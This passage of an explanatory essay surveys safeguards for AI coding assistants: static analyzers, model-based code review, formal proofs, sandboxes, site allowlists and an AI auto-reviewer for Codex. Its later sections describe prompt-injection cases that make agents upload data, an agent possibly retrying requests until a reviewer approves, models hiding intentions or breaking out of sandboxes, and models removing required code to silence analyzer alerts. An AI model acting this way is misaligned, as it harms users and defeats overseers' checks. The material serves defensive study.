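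A complete file may still depend on code that the analyzer doesn't have. Suppose the third line of the draft used a function called tidy from another file. If the analyzer assumes that tidy returns the address, it will raise false alarms whenever tidy removes it. If it assumes that tidy removes the address, it will miss real leaks. The analyzer can avoid these assumptions by examining the whole project and every package it uses, but this takes longer, and the next update to a package can change the result.

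Some code doesn't exist yet when a program is checked. Many legitimate programs download updates or extra features while they run. A static analyzer can report that a program runs whatever it receives from a certain address, but it can't examine what that address will send next month.

An analyzer can also miss problems in languages it doesn't cover. The 2023 detector covered C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust, but not shell commands, which coding assistants use for much of their work. One file can also contain several languages. For example, a Python program usually stores a database query as quoted text, and an analyzer that covers only Python has no rules for checking the query.

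Sometimes the flaw is something the programmer left out. A web page might show a customer's orders without first checking who is asking, yet every line of its code may be correct. Lunghi and colleagues note that pattern-based rules can't detect a missing permission check like this or a mistake in business logic.

Obfuscation can hide even the patterns the rules cover, as Moser and colleagues showed by rewriting worms. Obfuscation matters less for code an assistant writes openly for a developer than for files from a stranger.

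### What a clean report is worth

Recall was far below 79% in a November 2026 study by Lunghi and colleagues. They used SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with tests that run each program to check whether it works and whether it is secure. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognizable pattern in the code, so the analyzers' rules had little to match. An analyzer's recall therefore depends heavily on whether its developers expected the mistakes in the code.

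An alert can still help a model write better code. In one method the researchers tried, Semgrep runs each time the model finishes a line, as long as the code so far is valid. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt, and lets the model continue. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag the solutions, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The model wrote 1.7 times as much text as it did without help.

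The same model reached 63.5% without an analyzer by criticizing and rewriting its own code, but this took 18.3 times as much text. On these tasks, the analyzer mainly reduced the amount of text needed to achieve the improvement.

Following an alert can also break a program. In another set of tasks, the instructions required a web server to accept connections from other machines, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Other machines typically could not reach the resulting server, so simulated attacks on it failed and the program looked more secure than it was.

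The analyzer's alert count is a poor measure of progress on security. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, methods guided by an analyzer produced significantly more working programs that triggered no alerts, but a separate assessment confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit of three methods meant to make models write safer code. They compared the verdicts of CodeQL and Bandit with tests that ran the programs and checked both function and security:

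| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to Bandit | Passed the tests | Didn't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude from these figures that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This count is harsh because it treats every broken program as a failure of the analyzer, though neither tool is designed to check whether a program works. In one of the audit's examples, PromSec wrote correct, secure code for creating a cryptographic key, but the code failed because it wasn't inside the function the tests required.

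Excluding the broken programs narrows the gap but doesn't close it. About 40% of PromSec's programs worked, and a third of those passed the tests, while CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of all PromSec's programs. PromSec is an especially hard case because it rewrites code until Bandit reports no issues, which can happen when a rewrite removes the program's functionality. The models in the audit were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and current ones would produce far fewer broken programs.

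For a guardrail, an alert from an analyzer is more informative than a clean report, which means only that none of the rules matched. The alert gives a line and a rule, so a developer can check it in a minute or two.

### Asking a language model to read the code

A language model doesn't need a rule for every mistake, and it can consider comments, names and neighboring files, so it might find a missing permission check that pattern matching can't. But models also flag a lot of safe code.

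Amazon measured this with its Deception Benchmark, released in September 2026. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes 14,822 samples in 16 languages, of which 9,695 count toward the score. About half are vulnerable. The others pair a pattern that looks dangerous with something that makes it harmless. For example, a program might use a visitor's text in a database query but pass it separately as a value, so the database never treats it as a command.

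In 2,707 of the scored samples, the protection is outside the program. For example, the code might let a visitor make the server contact other machines inside the company, while a network rule blocks those connections. The same code would be vulnerable at a company without that rule, so the model has to check the network rules to determine whether the code is safe.

Amazon tested 12 models in two ways. In one, it asked directly whether the code was vulnerable. In the other, it used what it calls proof-of-exploit prompting, which asks the model to back up its verdict with a way to exploit the flaw. These are the results for five of the models:

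| Model | Safe code flagged, direct question | Flaws missed, direct question | Safe code flagged, proof requested | Flaws missed, proof requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |

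When asked directly, most models labeled nearly every program vulnerable. They missed almost no flaws, but a guardrail that relied on these labels would also have blocked most of the safe programs. Asking for proof removed many false alarms but made the models miss more real flaws. AWS considers 10% the highest acceptable rate for either false alarms or missed flaws, and no model stayed below 10% on both.

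This tendency also casts doubt on one result in the audit of secure code generation. GPT-4o judged only 7% to 21% of the programs secure, much closer to the test results than CodeQL's verdicts. But a model that calls most code insecure will seem accurate when most of the code is bad.

The error rates should be lower on ordinary code, because Amazon made a sample harder whenever a model classified it correctly and left out the ones that stayed easy (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*). This may also be why Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, was right more often than GPT-5.6 Sol under both kinds of prompt. If Amazon selected samples that fooled the newest models, those models were at a disadvantage. Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models weren't among the 12 models tested.

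The labels seem reliable. Several reviewers judged each sample independently, and Amazon stopped scoring a sample if the reviewers couldn't agree. People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Different models find different flaws, so using several doesn't automatically solve the problem. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 possible flaws by removing duplicates and false alarms. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by a single model.

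A guardrail that acted only when all three agents agreed would have ignored 120 of the 121. One that acted on any model's finding would have had to handle all 446. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since one model can also find different flaws each time it searches the same code.

### Combining analysis, reasoning and tests

Amazon gave each model one attempt and no tools, and it acknowledges that a system with several steps might do better. OpenAnt is a system of this kind. Nahum Korda and Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic released it to the public in June 2026. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, ran it on eight well-known open-source projects, including WordPress and the cryptographic library OpenSSL, with 64,132 functions in total:

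1. A parser extracts every function and records which functions call which others.
2. The system finds the places where outside input enters, such as functions that answer web requests. It keeps only the functions that this input can reach, which left 2,281.
3. A language model explores the code around each of these and keeps the ones that an outsider might be able to exploit. This left 586.
4. A stronger model works out what each one does, where its input comes from and what could go wrong. It flagged 376.
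5. The model then takes the part of an attacker who has only a web browser and no administrator's password. It tries several approaches and rejects any that would harm nobody except the attacker. This left 190.
6. A model writes a test for each remaining flaw, and the system runs it in an isolated container. The tests reproduced 144.

Static analysis eliminates 96% of the functions before any model is involved. The whole run cost $1,461, or about $10 for each flaw that the tests reproduced. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without this filter.

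The fifth step addresses the weakness that the Deception Benchmark exposed. This step rejected about half of the flagged functions, often because the program already cleaned the input or required a login. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

A reproduced flaw is strong evidence, but the model writes both the attack and the test environment, which may lack a protection that a real installation has, such as a network rule. The 46 flaws that the tests didn't reproduce may still be real. Only 13 of those tests ran properly and failed to reproduce the flaw, while most of the rest were inconclusive or ended in an error.

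Korda and Evron didn't measure recall, so it's unclear how many flaws OpenAnt missed. They reasonably argue that existing collections of known flaws are unsuitable for measuring it, partly because models may have seen them in training and partly because many of the labels are wrong. They also acknowledge that a failed attack doesn't prove the code is safe. Amazon makes the same point about systems with many steps, where nothing can confirm that a flaw is absent the way a working exploit confirms that one is present.

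OpenAnt is too slow and expensive to run on every answer from a coding assistant, though a company could run it before releasing a new version of its software. Like CodeShield, it looks for mistakes that an outsider could exploit. A program deliberately written to delete files on a certain date needs no outside input, so OpenAnt's second step would probably discard the harmful function before any model read it.

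### Proving that a program has a property

Formal verification can provide the assurance that tests and alerts can't. It produces a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input it might receive. The corrected version of the shop's report is short enough to show how this works:

```
customers = set()
for order in orders:
    customers.add(order.email)
print(len(customers))
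```

Suppose the shop wants to be sure that the report never counts more customers than there are orders:

1. Before the loop starts, the program has processed no orders and the set is empty, so the property holds.
2. Each pass through the loop processes one more order and adds at most one address. If the set had at most k addresses after k orders, it has at most k + 1 after k + 1 orders.
3. The property therefore still holds when the loop ends, however many orders there are.

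This argument covers every list of orders, whereas a tester could try a thousand lists and still not know whether the program would handle the next one correctly. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns only one program.

Proofs about real software are much longer, and until recently they took experts years to write. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that a model could do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library on average (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

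A proof that long is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can accept or reject it regardless of how it was written. People still have to read the statement of what was proved, because a correct proof of the wrong property is useless.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project whose test programs feed many generated inputs into open-source software to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover the parts of each library that the test programs use, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The programs could still fail on a real machine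 that differs from that model.

Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking one usually takes much less. A company could therefore require its coding assistant to supply a proof along with the code, and a guardrail far weaker than the assistant could check it. This would avoid the difficulty that Ball and colleagues identified for weak filters, but it would work only for properties that someone had written down in advance.

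"Doesn't crash" is easy to specify, but it doesn't separate safe programs from malicious ones, since well-made ransomware doesn't crash either. To prove that a program is "not malicious", someone first has to restate that as a claim about what the program does. For the monthly report, the shop could require that the program never opens a network connection and never changes a file. Both requirements are precise enough to prove, and together they would rule out stealing data over the network and destroying data.

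The same rules would block the function that emails the report to the accountant. The shop could let that function send data, but only to the address in the settings file. A proof could show that the function follows this rule, but not that the address belongs to the accountant.

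## Running code in a sandbox

The shop could enforce its rules for the monthly report without proving anything about the code. If the report program runs in a sandbox with no network connection and no permission to change files, it can't send data out or destroy any. This approach, called confinement, limits the damage when someone misjudges a program.

Security researchers also use sandboxes for dynamic analysis, in which they run a suspicious program, record what it does, and judge it from the record. A sandbox built for this has to let the program act fairly freely, or there would be little to record, while one built for confinement should allow only what the job requires.

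### What a sandbox records

A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network on its own. It has to go through the operating system, using requests known as system calls, and a sandbox can log them. For the shop's report, the log might show this:

- **Files:** read the list of orders, changed nothing
- **Processes:** started no other programs
- **Network:** made no connections

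Most of the disguises that fool static analysis have little effect on such a log.

For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) built a sandbox that looked like an office computer, with popular applications and ordinary files. It recorded the files each program used, the commands it ran, the Windows settings it changed and the websites it contacted. The researchers gave the malware full internet access over a separate line, which a sandbox meant for confinement would not allow.

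### Why a quiet run proves little

A log covers only what a program did on that run. This one does nothing visible for eleven months of the year:

```
from datetime import date

if date.today().month == 12:
    print("Happy holidays!")
```

An analyst who suspects the date matters can set the sandbox's clock forward. But the greeting could depend on a name the user types, or on whether a printer is connected, and nobody can try every combination.

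Real malware varies in this way, sometimes without being designed to evade detection. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj et al., 2021) gives the example of a worm called Ramnit. On a vulnerable version of Windows 7, it exploits a flaw to gain more control, which leaves distinctive traces. If it already has administrator privileges or is running on a different version of Windows, it skips that step. A detection rule based on those traces would miss the worm on many victims' computers.

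Avllazagaj and colleagues measured these differences across 7.6 million program runs on 5.4 million real Windows computers. The number of actions varied six times as much from one computer to another for malware as for harmless programs, and the number of files created varied 15 times as much. They found a single run inconclusive for writing detection rules, but several runs helped a lot. File names collected from three computers covered 90% of a program's runs on average.

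Those were real victims' computers, though, and some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing malicious if it finds them. How common this is isn't known exactly. Earlier estimates collected in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) range from 0.03% to 81% of samples, partly because they use different definitions. The lowest figure counts only tricks aimed at one particular sandbox. Dambra and colleagues cite more recent measurements of 40% to 80% for malware that uses at least one evasive technique.

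Running a program for longer helps less than one might expect. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) found in *Does every second count?* that 98% of the code that malware executed in a sandbox had first run within two minutes. That percentage excludes code that never ran during the test, such as code set to run only in December.

### How much observation adds

Dambra and colleagues collected 67,000 malicious programs from 670 families (groups of related malware) and 16,611 harmless ones. They trained classifiers on features of the files, on sandbox records, or on both:

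| Evidence | Precision | Recall | Families told apart perfectly from harmless programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.6% | 95.7% | 36% |
| Dynamic | 94.5% | 89.2% | 69% |
| Both | 96.3% | 93.4% | 67% |

Sandbox records worked perfectly for many more families but failed almost completely on some others, so overall recall was lower. The comparison favors static analysis in one respect, because at least 20 antivirus products already recognized over 93% of the malware, which suggests that much of it was easy to identify from the file. It also favors dynamic analysis, because the researchers discarded programs that did nothing in the sandbox, which that method would miss.

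Results for software packages are mixed too. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. One tool, Packj, can read a package or run it. When it only read the packages, it caught 98.7% of the malicious ones but flagged about 86% of the harmless ones. When it ran them, it caught 95.5% and flagged about 64%. GuardDog, which only reads packages but follows data through the code, caught 89.9% and flagged about 2.5% of the harmless ones. So a tool's rules for interpreting the evidence can matter more than whether it runs the code.

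Dynamic analysis helped much more in a November 2026 study of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to teach an AI agent a task. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 140 skills, 80 of them malicious. The model's F1 score was 0.70 with only the skill's contents, 0.85 with sandbox evidence added, and 0.89 with static findings added as well. The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 harmless ones.

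Some of that gain may come from a second model's opinion of the skill's instructions rather than from observed behavior. This model, an AI agent in the sandbox, tries out the skill with dummy data but skips anything dangerous, such as sending real credentials, and records each skipped instruction and its reason for skipping it. Truong-Le and colleagues keep these statements separate from logged actions, and they warn that one run without malicious activity doesn't prove a skill is benign.

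Detectors that work well in a sandbox may also perform worse on real computers. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied detectors that catch about 95% of malware in sandbox records with a false positive rate of 1%. At the same false positive rate, detectors trained on sandbox records caught only about 17% of malware on real computers. Training on records from real computers raised this to about 49%, and further improvements raised it to 52%.

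The real computers were a harder test because an antivirus product had already removed the malware it could recognize. The detectors had also learned to associate very short records with malware, because malware often stops early when it detects a sandbox. On a victim's computer the same malware keeps running, so that clue no longer helps. A guardrail that screens only code that other checks have passed would face a similarly difficult set of cases.

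### The delay for an interactive assistant

Dambra and colleagues ran each program for up to five minutes. In the npm study, Packj took 17.9 seconds to run and analyze a typical package, while GuardDog took 2.55 seconds to read one. *Pack-A-Mal* (2025) reports that its dynamic analysis of packages adds minimal overhead, but even a fast monitor has to wait while the program runs.

If an assistant runs 50 commands in an afternoon, an 18-second trial run before each would add 15 minutes, and a two-minute trial would add an hour and 40 minutes. Few developers would accept either delay when CodeShield's static check typically takes less than a tenth of a second. Kaya and colleagues likewise rule out trial runs for antivirus software on users' computers because of "unacceptable delays".

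Running only suspicious code saves most of this time. The system in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) runs an agent skill in a sandbox only if a first check and an independent scanner have both flagged it. It then labels the skill malicious only if the log contains a specific harmful action. These requirements protect honest authors from false accusations, but a malicious skill that gets past either check never reaches the sandbox.

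A trial run makes more sense for installing a new package or skill, which happens less often than running a command. An assistant can run everyday commands just once, in a sandbox, and keep the log.

### What Codex's defaults restrict

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on the user's own computer have no network access by default and can change files only in temporary folders and the workspace, normally the project's folder. The operating system enforces these limits, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux.

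The operating system handles every system call, so it can refuse a call as easily as log it. It doesn't have to predict what a program will do, which avoids the difficulty that Rice's theorem describes. A clever explanation might sway a classifier, but it can't change which calls the operating system allows. However, the operating system can't check a command's purpose, so it blocks harmless downloads along with hostile ones.

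With the network off, a planted instruction can't make a command upload the shop's customer list or download malware. But Codex also needs approval for ordinary tasks that use the network, such as installing a missing component or pushing finished work to GitHub. It can still search the web, but by default it gets pages from OpenAI's stored index instead of live sites. This lowers the risk of reading a recently planted instruction, though OpenAI advises users to distrust the stored pages too.

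The limit on edits keeps a mistaken command from damaging the operating system or other projects. If the shop keeps code for its website and its reports in separate folders, Codex needs approval to change both in one task. Even inside the workspace, Codex can't freely change its own settings or the folder where Git stores a project's history. Protecting the history makes it easier to recover from a bad edit, but it also means Codex needs approval to record a new version in Git.

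These defaults do little to restrict what Codex can read. With the network off, a command can't send the shop's database password to a stranger, but Codex can still open the settings file and pass its contents to the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of rules, still in testing, that lets users block access to such files by name. The shop would have to list every file that contains a secret, and Codex couldn't help with a faulty setting in a file it can't open.

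A sandbox also can't prevent harm that its own rules allow, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out. An assistant with permission to edit a project can still ruin it, for example by deleting files the developer wanted when asked to "clean the folder". OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. When a folder has no version history, OpenAI recommends letting Codex read it but not change it.

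Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in a container on OpenAI's computers, so its commands can't reach the user's machine. Setup scripts first install what the project needs, using the internet and any passwords the user has provided for setup. Before the agent begins work, Codex removes those passwords and, by default, turns off internet access. Planted text that the agent reads later can't make it leak the passwords, but the agent also can't use them for legitimate work, such as testing a connection to a private database.

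Several incidents in 2026 showed that people can misconfigure a sandbox and that a capable model can break out of one. These include the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Vaughan (2026) discusses in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*.

### Lists of allowed sites

OpenAI launched the cloud version with no internet access for the agent. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose whether to allow it, partly because the agent often turned out to need another component halfway through a task. They can now turn on access for each project and list the sites the agent may reach.

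OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the danger with a planted bug report that asks the agent to run a command. The command sends a description of the project's latest change to a stranger's website. If the agent can only reach websites on an approved list, and this one isn't on it, the command fails even if the model follows the planted instruction.

Writing the list of allowed sites takes some trial and error, so OpenAI offers a ready-made one with about 70 sites where programmers commonly get components. It includes GitHub, so a thief with a GitHub account could still receive stolen data there. Users can add a rule that permits only web requests meant for fetching information. This blocks ordinary uploads to the thief, but it also blocks the developer's own uploads.

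On the user's computer, Codex can apply similar lists to every program a command starts. A block always overrides a permission, and addresses inside the company's private network are off limits unless the user allows them. One weakness is that a website's name can point to different machines at different times. Codex checks which machine a name points to before connecting, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

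Other companies have chosen different defaults. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* says Copilot's cloud agent starts with a firewall and a recommended list of sites for downloading components. If the firewall blocks a request while the agent is preparing a proposed change, Copilot adds a warning to the proposal so the developer can see why something failed. Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets them run every command without approval. It warns that attackers could use prompt injection to make an agent upload code, and it lets customers restrict which sites agents can reach. This default makes the first session easier, but customers have to set the restrictions themselves, and some may never open the settings.

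### A reviewer at the boundary

Some useful actions need access outside the sandbox, and by default Codex asks the user to approve each one. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests can make users less safe, because people get tired and approve commands they don't understand, write rules that allow far too much, or turn the sandbox off. OpenAI's staff can't turn it off, because the company's settings for their computers permit only sandboxed modes.

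Auto-review sends these requests to a second AI agent instead. Its policy rules out critical-risk actions and requires good evidence that the user authorized any high-risk ones. If the review crashes or runs out of time, the action doesn't go ahead.

In this mode, Codex stopped to wait for a person's approval about 200 times less often than when users approved every request themselves. In a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%, so if the staff were right, it wrongly refused about one in 110. Codex receives the reason for each refusal, but the system ends the attempt after repeated refusals, in case Codex is trying to keep making requests until the reviewer approves one.

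The reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases, but the rate falls to 90.2% if destructive deletions and altered data are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. On a harder test with sequences of actions, the reviewer refused at least one action in 96.1% of cases. This measure is generous because the refusal may come after an earlier action has already caused damage.

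OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer, set to reason only briefly. It found that stronger models were better at recognizing risks and what the user wanted. A stronger reviewer would still depend on its instructions, as the reported git push error showed. It also couldn't stop a model that hid its intentions and did damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

### Code that leaves the sandbox

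A sandbox protects the machine it runs on. Suppose someone asks Codex for a program that encrypts every file in a folder. Codex writes it and tests it on dummy files, with the network off and all changes confined to the workspace. Nothing crosses the sandbox boundary, so the reviewer never examines the program. The user then copies the program to a memory stick and runs it on someone else's computer, where none of Codex's restrictions apply.

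A stricter sandbox wouldn't help the victim, because the user is entitled to take the finished code. To prevent this kind of misuse, the AI company has to refuse the request or block the answer, so it still has to judge the program and the person who wants it. Sandboxes are much better at protecting the user from a careless command or a planted instruction.

Even an honest developer eventually moves code out of the sandbox. The shop's report function may pass every test on invented orders, then run each month on a server with real customer data and an internet connection. The shop can restrict that server too, for example by letting it contact only the database and the company's email service.
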